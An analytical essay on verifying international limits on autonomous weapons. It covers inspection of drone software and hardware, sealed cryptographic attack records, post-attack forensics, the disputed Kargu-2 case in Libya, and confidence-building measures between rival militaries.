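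One reason to try to set a threshold anyway is Fujimoto and Benz's argument that each country may be safer if its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons, even though it does not trust those humans. A threshold that applied equally to both sides would serve this interest. But a country that depended more on drones, or faced more jamming, would give up more than its rival, so governments might not see the same threshold as equal treatment.

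A threshold might also protect a weapon that does harm in either mode. A drone that drops grenades on villagers, for example, would pass the test if a human chose each victim and converting the drone to autonomous operation took a year. Its manufacturer could then advertise it as meeting an international standard. Supporters of a threshold can reply that the laws of war prohibit the attack whoever selects the target, and that no single rule has to prevent every kind of harm. This is a good reply as long as the agreement clearly states that a slow switching time does not make a weapon lawful.

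## Inspecting weapons for an autonomous mode

A switching-time threshold gives warning only if outsiders can tell that a military has switched or converted its weapons. Suppose a treaty allows remotely controlled drones but bans autonomous ones, and an inspector is examining a drone in a hangar. She has no attack to investigate yet, but she could ask to read the drone's software, where an autonomous mode would be.

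### Reading the software

The inspector can prove that the drone has an autonomous mode by finding it, but to prove that it has none, she has to rule one out everywhere in the code. Gubrud and Altmann consider this "virtually impossible" and expect states to reject the attempt as far too intrusive.

Inspecting a trained AI model is difficult partly because nobody writes it line by line. Training sets the model's parameters, and Mittelsteadt (2021) writes in *AI Verification* that even talented engineers may be unable to decipher the result. An inspector might see that a model takes in video and puts out numbers, but not whether those numbers help a drone avoid trees or choose vehicles to attack. Researchers are developing ways to interpret such models, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce conclusive evidence that AI experts in general would accept.

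Even if inspectors can read a drone's code, they might not be able to tell whether it has an autonomous mode, because an autonomous drone's software may differ by only one line from that of a semi-autonomous drone that finds and ranks targets for its pilot.

The code would also show an enemy how the drone recognises a tank, and therefore how to disguise one. And because the military could load different software within hours of an inspection, Mittelsteadt says inspections offer certainty only "in the very short term".

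### What the commission and Altmann disagree about

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the government on AI and defence, called arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable" in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* (2021). It reasoned that inspectors would need access to weapons' code at short notice, and that states would refuse because such access would endanger the weapons' security.

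Altmann agreed in 2024 that it is virtually impossible for an inspector to confirm that a drone in its hangar has no autonomous mode, but he replied that verification is possible using the secure attack records that he and Gubrud proposed in 2013. The commission had also suggested that weapons could produce records for inspectors to spot-check. The two sides therefore largely agree about inspections before an attack, but disagree about whether a ban is worth having without them.

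Altmann suspects that doubts about verification are sometimes a pretext. Such doubts were prominent when the US Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999. The government then commissioned technical studies, published in 2002 and 2012, but the US still has not ratified the treaty. Better inspections might not have changed the commission's position on autonomous weapons either, since it also objected that states had no agreed definition and that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises. But it did not rule out narrower, verifiable limits, and it asked the defence and energy departments to develop technology to check them.

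Lamberth and Scharre (2023) are more hopeful. They think states could ban some military uses of AI and could verify compliance in several ways, though verification is challenging for any software. Diplomats may soon need to decide who is right, because CCW members agreed in November to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

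### Inspecting only the trigger

Mittelsteadt's main proposal is to treat a weapon's software as separate subsystems, such as those for a drone's navigation, communications and firing. States would open a few of these to inspectors as "verification zones" and keep the rest closed. Inspectors would assume that any closed subsystem contains AI.

The inspector would read the code that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. The drone passes if they can come only from an open part under human control, and fails if they can come from a closed part. A short program called a checkpoint could sit between the closed and open parts, letting a navigation AI send a target's coordinates but blocking any command to fire. The inspector would then have to understand only that program instead of the whole drone.

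This is an improvement, but a checkpoint can only show that a command arrived through the operator's channel. Software in the control station could send the same command with no operator present, so inspectors would have to examine the station too. The idea also works better for drones that fire missiles than for drones that crash into their targets, because steering a crashing drone is part of the attack. For those drones, inspectors might have to check the circuit that arms the warhead instead.

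Mittelsteadt accepts that many existing weapons could not easily be divided into zones like this. Militaries would have to design the zones into new weapons, and the openness would make those weapons easier to hack.

### Chips, radio links and cameras

Inspectors could examine a weapon's hardware instead of its code. AI models need many calculations at once, which specialised AI chips do much faster than ordinary processors. Kallenborn (2025) argues in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that the absence of an AI chip is strong evidence that a drone lacks autonomous capabilities, but that its presence is not conclusive. A drone may use such a chip to process video or home in on a target even though a human makes every decision to attack. Kallenborn is discussing drones recovered after use, but the same reasoning applies to drones inspected in a hangar.

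Some invented figures show how lopsided this evidence is. Suppose the inspector initially puts the chance that a type of large drone has an autonomous mode at 50%. Suppose also that AI chips are in 95% of large drones with such a mode and 60% of those without one. Mittelsteadt warns that small drones may manage with ordinary processors, so for small drones, suppose the 95% falls to 70% and the other figures stay the same.

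| What the inspector finds | Chance of an autonomous mode, large drone | Chance of an autonomous mode, small drone |
|---|---|---|
| An AI chip | 61% | 54% |
| No AI chip | 11% | 43% |

For the large drone, finding no chip cuts the probability from 50% to 11%, while finding one raises it only to 61%. For the small drone, neither result changes the probability much. This is a serious limitation because armies buy small drones in the greatest numbers.

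Kallenborn considers it strong evidence of autonomy if a drone cannot receive remote commands. A receiver is weak evidence of human control, because the software can ignore it. Inspectors should also check for a fibre-optic cable before concluding that a drone has no control link. A missile that flies to fixed coordinates needs no link even though a human chose its target, so a missing link is most suspicious in a weapon that can also search for targets.

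Cameras are a less useful clue. A drone needs a camera or other sensor to find a target by itself, but a remote pilot usually needs a camera too, so inspectors would find one on most drones they examined.

Inspectors would also have to open enough drones to have a good chance of finding a banned chip. If 50 of a base's 1,000 drones contained one, opening 20 at random would give inspectors nearly a two-thirds chance of finding at least one of the 50. For a 95% chance, they would need to open 57. Mittelsteadt sees hardware checks as a first pass to identify weapons that deserve a closer look, which seems about right.

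### Watching tests and exercises

Armies have to practise with new weapons, and outsiders may be able to watch. Altmann would require states to accept observers at exercises, as European states do for conventional forces under the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency.

Observers could look for behaviour that human operators could not produce. Kallenborn suggests very fast reactions, and large groups of drones that adapt to events. Suppose 300 drones turn towards 300 different targets within ten seconds, and the observers can see 20 operators. If each decision takes five seconds, the operators could have made only 40 decisions. Software probably chose most of the targets, unless the operators had assigned them before take-off. Similarly, Kallenborn mentions that drones following pre-programmed GPS routes can look as if they are coordinating.

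A military could hide an autonomous mode during exercises by leaving it off while foreigners are watching, or by adding a delay so that its drones seem to react at human speed. Exercises are therefore better for confirming that a military has an autonomous mode than for ruling one out. Tests come before a weapon enters service, so someone who noticed them might have months of warning. But if the military ran the tests under human supervision, an observer might mistake a future autonomous weapon for a supervised one.

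### Declared sites and hidden ones

A treaty could require states to declare their drone bases, factories and test ranges. Inspectors could visit these sites, tag the drones and install tamper-proof monitoring devices. Gubrud and Altmann list all three as established techniques. A missing tag or a broken seal would be suspicious, even if nobody could tell what the software did.

Inspections that rely on declarations can miss undeclared work. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), an older IAEA system concentrated on declared nuclear facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. These failures were not disastrous, because every weapons programme involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Work on targeting software would be easier to hide than a nuclear plant.

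Inspectors could ask to visit a suspicious site that a state had not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows such "challenge inspections", but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that nobody has carried one out. A similar right for autonomous weapons might deter some cheating, but governments might not use it.

### Satellites and intercepted orders

Governments can also monitor each other without permission. Fujimoto and Benz note that states routinely use satellites and electronic surveillance to check compliance with arms control agreements. A satellite could photograph a new test range or rows of drones beside a runway, but not the drones' software.

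Intercepted messages could reveal more. Kallenborn suggests listening for orders or discussions about using autonomous weapons, and studying doctrine and training for signs that a military is preparing to use them. Of the methods available before an attack, interception is the most likely to detect a mode change quickly. If a minister authorised the change by radio, a listener might learn of it before the crew acted. But interception would miss the same order if a captain gave it to a sailor in person.

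A fleet of drones that transmits no video might also attract attention. The drones could be operating autonomously, or their operators could be controlling them through cables.

### Proving which software is running

None of these methods shows whether a military has changed a drone's software since the last inspection, but cryptography might. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters, and changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string. Mittelsteadt demonstrates this with the Book of Genesis, whose 39,808 words become 64 characters. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the text, so an inspector could keep the hash of a drone's code without learning any of its secrets. If a later hash did not match, the inspector would know the code had changed.

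Mittelsteadt imagines a device on the drone that regularly calculates the hash and broadcasts it. Broadcasting every ten minutes could cut the time to detect a software conversion from months to minutes, plus the time needed to confirm it. But each routine update would also change the hash, so inspectors would have to approve updates or investigate many false alarms. In wartime, regular broadcasts could also give away the drone's position.

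More fundamentally, a matching hash proves only that the code hasn't changed. If the autonomous mode was already installed, selecting it may not change the code. If the drone's own software reports the hash, a cheater could program it to repeat the old hash. The measuring device therefore has to be independent of the software it checks.

One independent option is to monitor the faint radiation that electronics emit while they run. A sensor would learn a drone's normal pattern and send an alert if the pattern changed. Mittelsteadt cites research in which a similar technique detected malware more than 99% of the time. That result is encouraging, but it applies only to malware, and a drone's emissions may also change as its chips wear out or when it flies near a radar jammer. The sensor he proposes for weapons is still theoretical.

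Other researchers are working on mathematical proofs that a particular AI model produced a particular output. These could let a military prove that it had run an approved model without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* cites 803 seconds as the time needed to produce one such proof for a language model with 13 billion parameters. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cover 22 kilometres in that time. Proofs should be faster for the much smaller models that drones can use, but they still would not rule out another model running alongside the approved one.

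### A chip that both sides trust

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a secure "guarantee processor" to AI chips. It could verifiably report what a chip had done, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. Their proposal is mainly for data centres, but they suggest that states might use the same technology to prove that their drones require a human in the loop.

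If the processor only reported on the drone, its owner could switch off the reports and break the rules at any moment. Losing the reports would warn the other side, and Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could still be stable if both sides wanted it and could respond in kind. A processor that enforced the rules would be stronger, because it would block autonomous operation even after the owner had decided to break them. But the owner might replace the whole chip with an unrestricted one when war began. Aarne and Petrie list this as an open question, along with how to turn a treaty's wording into rules that a chip can check.

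Each side would also have to trust that the other had not built in a hidden weakness. One proposed solution is to use two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if their outputs differ. That safeguard might be acceptable in a data centre, but it would be alarming in a weapon, because a rival could in principle design its processor to start giving different outputs on the first day of a war and so disable every drone that contained it.

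Aarne and Petrie describe their ideas for weapons as "still quite speculative", and Fujimoto and Benz, writing a year later, say that international inspectors would need a trusted computing system that does not exist yet. Public research on chips for weapons therefore appears to be at the design stage. Fujimoto and Benz also propose monitoring the computing power that militaries use to develop AI, if research confirms that more computing power means more risk. Such monitoring might reveal work on a very large model, but probably not on a small classifier that recognises tanks.

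### Detection times and exposed secrets

No source appears to have measured how quickly any of these methods would detect an autonomous mode. The estimates below are based on how each method works, assuming it works as intended.

| Method | When it might reveal a conversion | Could it reveal a mode change? | Secrets at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the software | Next visit | Only by checking the setting during a visit | How the weapon recognises targets |
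| Checking the parts | Next visit, if the parts have changed | No | Sensor quality and design |
| Watching tests and exercises | Months before the weapon enters service | Only if the crew uses the mode while observers are present | Tactics and reaction speed |
| Visiting declared sites | Next visit | No | Numbers and locations of weapons |
| Satellites | Days or weeks after visible work begins | No | The watching state's capabilities |
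| Intercepted messages | Any time, with luck | Yes, perhaps within minutes | The watching state's sources |
| Hashes sent by the weapon | Minutes | Not if the code stays the same | The weapon's position |
| Guarantee processor | Minutes | Perhaps, if it monitors the setting | Details of the weapon's electronics |

Combining several methods would make cheating harder, but it would also expose more about the weapons. An inspector who had identified a drone's chip on one visit and timed its reactions at an exercise could estimate the size of the model it was running, which neither visit was meant to reveal. An article in War on the Rocks describes this as a general difficulty with AI agreements, in which solving one verification problem can make another worse. Companies are developing their own tools for checking AI systems. Oxford AIGI, a research group that calls itself cautiously optimistic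 about AI verification, would be surprised if those tools protected secrets as well as states demand in arms control.

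## Establishing after an attack whether a human ordered it

Switching a weapon to autonomous operation can take one second and leave nothing for an inspector to find. The attack that follows is much harder to hide because it happens at a particular time and place, often in front of witnesses, and may leave wreckage and recordings. Gubrud and Altmann, as well as Kallenborn, therefore want inspectors to check how a military used its weapons rather than what the weapons could have done.

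Inspectors can look for production of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons because those weapons need special materials, equipment and skills. Kallenborn points out that a simple autonomous weapon needs only basic programming, and that hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot at targets by themselves. He would rather establish whether a military used an autonomous weapon in combat, and punish that military if it did.

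Checking after an attack whether a human ordered it gives no warning. Altmann expects inspectors to examine an attack months afterward, though probably not much more than a year. The check can therefore work only as a deterrent. It might deter a government that expects to face sanctions a year from now, but probably not one that expects to win a war in two weeks. Kallenborn accepts that some militaries would use autonomous weapons anyway, and hopes mainly to deter the worst uses.

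### A sealed record of every attack

Gubrud and Altmann designed their scheme for a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons but allow remotely controlled and semi-autonomous ones. A human would have to select every target, so a supervisor with a stop button would not be enough. Each attack would go through these steps:

1. The operator's console saves what the operator saw, the commands the operator gave, and a video of the operator's hands on the controls. It also saves codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. These might come from physical keys without which the weapon does not work.
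2. A recorder on the console computes a hash of this record and stores it with the time of the command to attack. Gubrud and Altmann call the recorder a "glass box" because, unlike a black box, its hardware and software are open to everyone. They call the hash and time together a "use of force identifier".
3. A glass box on the weapon detects the shot and stores its time, along with a hash of the weapon's own data.
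4. Immediately after the shot, the console sends its identifier to the weapon's glass box, which keeps a copy. The copy shows that the weapon and the console were in contact.
5. Inspectors visit from time to time, check that the boxes work, and copy the identifiers into an international store. The military keeps the records themselves.
6. If someone later questions an attack, the inspectors ask for the record, compute its hash again and compare the result with the stored one.

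Because inspectors hold a hash of the record, a military can keep the record itself secret for months but cannot alter it undetected. If an officer cut two seconds from the video, the record would no longer match the hash. Inspectors cannot reconstruct the video from the hash.

Gubrud and Altmann write that a thief who broke into the store would find only "strings of gibberish". The hashes would be unreadable, but the thief could learn from the time beside each one when the attacks happened and how many there were. That information is probably harmless after several months. It might matter more in Altmann's 2024 version, which would let inspectors download the codes more often, through a secure channel to a national server.

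Altmann also proposes that inspectors pick some attacks at random instead of waiting for a suspicion. If the full records would show that no human chose the target in 1% of a military's recorded attacks, inspectors who opened 300 records at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one such attack, whether the military had made 10,000 attacks or a million.

The technology looks manageable. Armed forces already routinely record their remotely controlled attacks, and Altmann expects the extra equipment to cost little compared with the weapons. But nobody appears to have built the whole system. In 2024, eleven years after the first proposal, Altmann was still calling for simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

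### One shot and three possible records

In a hypothetical example, a drone launches a missile at a truck, and the drone's glass box logs the launch at 14:03:10.8. Inspectors then look for the matching command from the console.

| Time of command | Time of launch | What the times suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10.0 | 14:03:10.8 | A human could have ordered the launch |
| 14:03:14.0 | 14:03:10.8 | The command came too late to cause the launch |
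| No command | 14:03:10.8 | No sign that a human ordered the launch |

In the top row, the inspectors would still want to check the record to see what the operator did. In the middle row, someone may have pressed the button after the missile was launched, to make an autonomous attack look like a human's. The bottom row could mean that the drone acted alone, but a broken recorder or a failed radio link would leave the same gap. A bad result is therefore a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

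The comparison works only if the two clocks agree. If the drone's clock ran four seconds fast, its box would log the launch at 14:03:14.8, and the late command in the middle row would appear to have come first. If the clock ran one second slow, the legitimate launch in the top row would look like a violation. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day, so the clocks would need frequent correction, usually from satellite signals. An enemy who jams a drone's radio may jam those signals too.

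The clocks would matter less if the console sent its identifier with the command instead of after the shot. The drone's box could then log both the identifier's arrival and the launch on its own clock.

### What a matching record proves

A matching hash shows that the military has not changed the record since the box sealed it, but the record could have been false from the start. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving that a particular person gave a command is difficult, and aim for an evidence trail that is hard to forge. Having two boxes helps, because a fake console video would have to agree with what the drone's own camera recorded. Software would also have to create the fake before the console sealed the record, which would have been extremely hard in 2013. AI-generated video has improved greatly since then, so video of someone's hands on the controls is now weaker evidence.

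Even a genuine record of a human command doesn't prove that the operator assessed the target, because an operator can approve every recommendation without looking at it. The record would still help to expose this. If it showed that 40 targets each appeared on the screen for less than a second before the operator approved them, investigators could reasonably doubt that anyone had assessed them.

Gubrud and Altmann set a much stricter standard than the Pentagon. The commander must have enough information to tell combatants from civilians "without relying on machine assessment", and must hold fire otherwise. They would also consider requiring the operator to take one unmistakable action to select the target and another to attack it. Viteznik's hypothetical naval officer, who approved a strike because the system was 94% confident, would fail this standard, and a recording of her screen would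 help show why. But the record covers only the moments just before the commands. If she had spent the previous ten minutes studying the boat, the record would omit that and she would look careless.

Defences such as Phalanx must be treated separately, because in automatic mode nobody gives a command for each shot. Gubrud and Altmann want inspectors to verify that an accountable person was in charge of these weapons too, while Altmann lists them as a subject for more research. The glass box could log every mode change and who made it. For Patriot, it would also have to log when launchers went from standby to ready, because that change started autonomous operation before the F-18 was lost. These logs would also provide the first reliable measurements of switching time.

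### Jamming and drones that destroy themselves

The scheme depends on the radio link, which is often the first thing a drone loses. If jamming cuts the link before the console has sent its identifier, the drone's box will contain no sign of a human command, even if a pilot chose the target a minute earlier. Autonomous operation is most useful to militaries when the enemy is jamming them, so the evidence is likely to be missing from the attacks inspectors would most want to check.

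A drone that crashes into its target also destroys any recorder on board. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. For the Bumblebee drone that hit a warehouse in Ukraine, this would have preserved the crew's choice of building and the last pictures before the link failed. Investigators could compare the chosen building with the one the drone hit. A match would make the crew's account credible, while a mismatch could mean either that the drone chose its own target or that it missed.

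This solution weakens the scheme, because both codes now come from one station that belongs to the attacker. No separate box records when the drone exploded, so investigators would need another source, such as video from the ground, to check the time. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for such weapons still have to be worked out.

### Weapons outside the scheme

Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register all their remotely operated weapons, but a state could keep some off the register. If one of these attacked, inspectors would find no identifier for the attack, and the state could deny owning the weapon. The denial would be plausible in a war where both armies bought the same commercial drones. Kallenborn mentions Conflict Armament Research, which traces the origins of drone components. This can lead investigators to a manufacturer or dealer, but not necessarily to the army that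 launched the drone.

The number of drones in a modern war also makes verification harder. Ukraine and Russia have both fielded more than a million, according to Kallenborn. A million codes from SHA-256, a widely used hash function, would fill only 32 megabytes, at 32 bytes each. Visiting the consoles would be much harder than storing the codes, because many drone crews work from cellars and trenches close to the front. Altmann's remote downloads would spare inspectors the journey, but then nobody would check that the boxes were intact and correctly installed.

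A government might still want such records for its own purposes. Aarne and Petrie argue that in a country whose military relied heavily on AI, whoever controlled the AI would in effect control the country. Strong guarantees about how the weapons behave could therefore help elected leaders keep command of their forces. An army that already kept sealed records for its own government would give up less by letting inspectors store the codes.

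### Reactions too fast for a human

Kallenborn's approach relies on what outsiders can observe or recover, so it works even if the attacker refuses to cooperate. One clue is reaction speed. Suppose a defender's camera films a truck leaving a barn, and a drone overhead turns to attack it a tenth of a second later. A pilot would need longer than that to see the truck and move a hand, and the radio link would add more delay. Unless the pilot had expected the truck and started the turn early, software probably made the decision. Ten such turns in a row would be stronger evidence than one, because they would be hard to explain as luck.

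A reaction too fast for a human is evidence that software controlled the weapon. Software can also be programmed to wait, so a slower reaction is not evidence of human control. If a drone turned after four seconds, for example, nobody could tell from the delay whether a pilot had reacted or software had waited.

To show that a machine chose the target, investigators would also have to time the drone's response to something new, like the truck leaving the barn. Few battlefields have cameras in the right place to record that. Rapid course corrections show that a machine was steering, but not that it chose the target, because homing software may correct a drone's course many times a second after a human has selected the target, as the Bumblebee's did on its way to the warehouse.

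A military could hide its drones' speed by adding a delay, as it could at an exercise, but it would then lose some of the advantage of using them. Altmann thinks faster reactions are probably the strongest military reason to want autonomous weapons. If fear of exposure made armies fight at human speed, the test would be useful even if it caught no one. But a slowed drone still needs no pilot or radio link, and an army facing heavy jamming may value those advantages more than speed.

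Altmann would also be suspicious of a swarm that split into more independent groups than operators could realistically control. But the number of groups is weaker evidence after an attack than at an exercise, where observers can count the operators. Investigators may not know how many operators took part, and an army with 300 trained pilots could fly 300 drones. Coordination is probably a better clue. If defenders shoot down one group and another changes course within a second to take over its targets, human pilots are unlikely to have coordinated the change.

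### What a recovered drone can show

Armies that use many drones also lose many, and investigators can examine the lost ones. *Drone Forensics* (2021) describes tests on six brands of drone that criminals commonly use. The researchers recovered locations, flight paths, photographs, videos and information about the owners. Kallenborn expects drones recovered in war to yield similar data.

A flight log containing both the pilot's commands and the drone's video could establish who chose the target. In a hypothetical case, the log shows the pilot's last command at 14:02. A tank first comes into view at 14:06, and the drone dives at it. If the log is genuine, no human selected that tank. Had the video instead shown the pilot marking the tank at 14:01, the drone would only have been finishing an attack that a human had started.

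Investigators would rarely find such a complete log. An attack drone that works as intended blows itself up, so they mostly recover drones that malfunctioned or were brought down, many of which will not have attacked anything. Kallenborn warns that military drones may encrypt their data or destroy their own electronics. Military drones also lack the publicly known parts and software that make commercial drones easier to examine. *Drone Forensics*, published by JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, adds that home-made and heavily modified drones are a growing problem for investigators.

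JAPCC also advises investigators to examine the whole system, including the remote controller, but in a war the controller usually stays with the attacker. The wreck might show that the drone received a command to attack, but not whether a person or a program sent it. That information is in the console record that Gubrud and Altmann want militaries to keep, so the two approaches would work better together.

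The army that the drone attacked usually holds the wreck and may want to make its enemy look guilty. If that army let an independent laboratory compute a hash of the drone's memory soon after recovery, it could later show that nobody had altered the data since then, but it could not rule out tampering in the few hours before the hash was computed.

The drone's data is more informative than its parts. From an AI chip or a missing radio receiver, investigators can infer something about what the drone could do, but not what it did in a particular attack. Kallenborn's proposal draws on work with Marcel Plichta, and in *Sherlock Drone* the two describe drone forensics as an emerging method. Kallenborn wants governments and other organisations to fund research into whether investigators can tell from a recovered weapon that it could operate autonomously, which suggests that no established test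 exists yet.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known allegation of an autonomous attack on people comes from the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored an arms embargo during the country's civil war. The panel says that in 2020, forces loyal to the UN-recognised government pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander, and that remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down his soldiers and supply convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that explodes close to its target. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

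The panel describes how the drones were programmed, but not whether an operator was in contact with them during any particular attack. The word "or" in its account also leaves unclear which weapon hit which convoy. Several news outlets took the account to mean that robots had hunted people on their own for the first time, which is more than the panel claimed.

Even the date of the attack is unclear. Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* suggests March 2020, when the government's offensive began, but the panel's list of embargo violations gives 27 May as the date it identified the Kargu-2 transfer. The drones may have arrived well before the panel noticed them, but its account of the fighting gives no time or place for any Kargu-2 attack. Without those details, inspectors under the glass-box scheme would not have known which record to ask for.

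*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Rešlová's teaching case for law students, reprints interviews from The Verge in which experts read the same passage differently. Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning to pick targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London agreed that the Kargu-2 could operate autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". He pointed out that long-range missiles and howitzers were also in use, which makes it harder to say what killed whom. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn reduces the dispute to whether an operator decided to use the autonomous mode against people, which he says would be difficult to verify.

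Turkey denied the allegation. Ismail Demir, head of its defence industry agency, said that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for the final order and never attack a target they cannot identify with complete certainty, according to TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*. He also said that Turkey had the technology to field such a capability. His assurance covers Turkish procedures, but the panel was describing operations by Libyan forces with Turkish advisers.

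Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that the manufacturer, STM, issued its own denial. According to EurAsian Times, its chief executive stressed the role of "a manual operator pressing a button". But pressing the button might select one particular soldier or start a search for any soldier in the area. In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann criticised the Pentagon's definition of target selection for the same ambiguity, asking whether an operator could just say "Go".

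STM had advertised that the drone's algorithms could respond to vehicles and people. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons* considers such marketing about as credible as a government's denials. It concludes that nobody can say whether the attack was autonomous. If the drones only locked onto objects and tracked them on video, they were closer to heat-seeking missiles. UNIDIR doubts that even taking one of the drones apart would give a clear answer.

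A console recording or a complete flight log might have been better evidence, but neither appears to have become public. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argues in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the debate misses the point, because commanders are responsible for an unlawful attack whether or not a human was supervising at the moment of the strike. He is more concerned about whether the drone could recognise retreating soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender.

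Nasu is right that the existing laws of war apply either way. But under a treaty that banned autonomous operation, investigators would have to establish who chose the target before they could say that anyone had broken it. The glass-box scheme might not have helped them in Libya. The panel lists the delivery of the Kargu-2 as a Turkish violation of the arms embargo, and a government that breaks an embargo to supply drones is unlikely to register them with inspectors.

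## Confidence-building measures and the international negotiations

Confidence-building measures, such as declarations, notifications and hotlines, are meant to reassure two governments that each suspect the other is about to switch its weapons to autonomous operation. Sealed records cannot provide that immediate reassurance, although they can show months later that a human ordered an attack. Confidence-building measures require less of states than inspections do, but they provide weaker evidence.

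### Why both sides might switch

In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack", in which two sides that both want peace may fight because each expects the other to strike first. Scharre applies the idea to autonomous weapons in *Army of None*. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer make a related argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017). Neither work is about switching time as such, but one can adapt their reasoning to it as five premises:

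1. Both sides have weapons that can switch to autonomous operation within seconds.
2. Autonomous weapons react faster, so the side that switches first has an advantage if fighting starts.
3. Neither side can see whether the other has switched.
4. Each side knows that the other faces the same temptation.
5. Once both have switched, their weapons can start or escalate a fight before a human can stop them.

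It is fairly well established that air defences can be switched to autonomous operation quickly and without a rival seeing the change. The advantage of switching first is more doubtful because it depends on the weapon. A ship that sets its Phalanx gun to automatic does no harm to a rival that wasn't going to attack. But if both sides have drone swarms built to destroy missile launchers, whichever attacks first may destroy the other's weapons on the ground.

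Altmann and Sauer worry most about swarms operating close to each other. If waiting for a human means losing the swarm, both sides will want software that shoots back immediately, and a glint of sunlight misclassified as a missile launch could then start a battle. Scharre compares this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms helped make American share prices fall and recover within about half an hour. The fall ended after an exchange's safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds, but no one has the authority to pause the weapons of two enemies.

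The comparison with share trading is imperfect. Drones have to fly to their targets, which takes longer than placing an order. But trading algorithms meet every day, while two hostile swarms might first meet during a crisis, so their designers would have little idea how they would interact.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how fear alone could lead a commander to switch to autonomous operation. It gives her side's losses on an arbitrary scale. The 10 in the bottom right represents the risk of an accident when no attack was coming.

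| Commander's choice | Rival attacks | Rival does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Keep human supervision | 100 | 0 |
| Switch to fully autonomous operation | 40 | 10 |

She minimises her expected loss by switching whenever she thinks the chance of an attack is above one in seven. If her rival has the same table and suspects that she has switched, he may raise his own estimate above one in seven and switch too, even if neither of them wants a war.

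Supervised defences can also calm a crisis. Suppose a gun in automatic mode, with a sailor watching, stops most incoming missiles and cuts the top left figure from 100 to 50. The commander should then remove the supervisor only if she thinks an attack is more likely than not. A captain who trusts the ship's defences can also wait to find out whether a radar blip is really a missile. This argument works well for weapons that can only hit what comes near them, but it is weaker for defences that protect a whole country, because a government that expects to survive retaliation may be more willing to attack.

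### What RAND's players did

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame on these questions and was published in 2020 by RAND, an American research institute. Human players represented the United States, China and other countries in an East Asian crisis. Their forces included many autonomous systems, and they decided how to use these forces and how much autonomy to allow them.

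Players put weapons into autonomous mode to show resolve, and the speed of the weapons led to unintended escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially those showing that the other side wanted to back down.

The game was exploratory, used no real targeting software, and was played before the drone war in Ukraine, so it is better evidence of how people might reason than of how likely escalation is. Players used autonomous mode to signal resolve, which works only if the rival learns of the switch. A system for announcing mode changes could therefore be used to threaten as well as to reassure.

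### Declarations and notices

Horowitz and Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (2021) contains the best-known list of confidence-building measures for military AI. The list includes markings that would signal how autonomous an uncrewed vehicle is, areas closed to autonomous systems, an agreement on incidents, and shared norms for testing. The paper does not appear to propose a list of weapons that have an autonomous mode. Gubrud and Altmann proposed something closer to this, a register of remotely operated weapons, but they designed it for a treaty with inspections.

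A rival would learn from a declaration which weapons need no conversion to operate autonomously and which lack an automatic mode. Declaring Phalanx would reveal almost nothing new, since the US Navy already describes its automatic mode in training manuals. But if a navy declared automatic defences on 40 of its 100 ships, an attacker would know to start with the other 60. Declaring types of weapon rather than individual ships would reveal less.

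States could cheat by leaving weapons off their declarations, or exaggerate to frighten their neighbours by declaring that every weapon has an autonomous mode. A software update could also make a declaration about drones out of date within an hour. Declarations are therefore more useful for guns and missile launchers than for the weapons whose status is hardest to judge.

Nobody appears to have proposed that states notify each other of mode changes. The closest idea is Horowitz and Scharre's markings, since a light or flag could in principle change with the mode. Under the Vienna Document, European states routinely announce large military exercises at least 42 days ahead, but a crew that needs its gun in automatic mode within ten seconds cannot give similar advance notice.

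A standing notice would be more practical. A navy could announce that its ships in a certain strait will use automatic defences from Monday to Friday, and advise aircraft to stay away and keep their identification signals on. That would directly help pilots of any nationality and make switching to automatic mode look less like preparation for an attack. But an enemy would also learn when the ships were less well defended.

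A government planning an attack could use a notification system to announce falsely that its weapons had returned to human control. It could also send so many notices that nobody read them. If 100 ships each reported two changes a month, the rival would receive 2,400 notices a year and might not be able to tell which one mattered.

### Distance instead of delay

Closing an area to autonomous weapons could provide warning even when the switch to autonomous operation takes one second. For example, two states could ban armed drones from a strip 50 kilometres wide along their border. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would need 30 minutes to cross it. Radar can detect the drone as it enters, whatever software it runs, so the defenders would have up to half an hour to respond.

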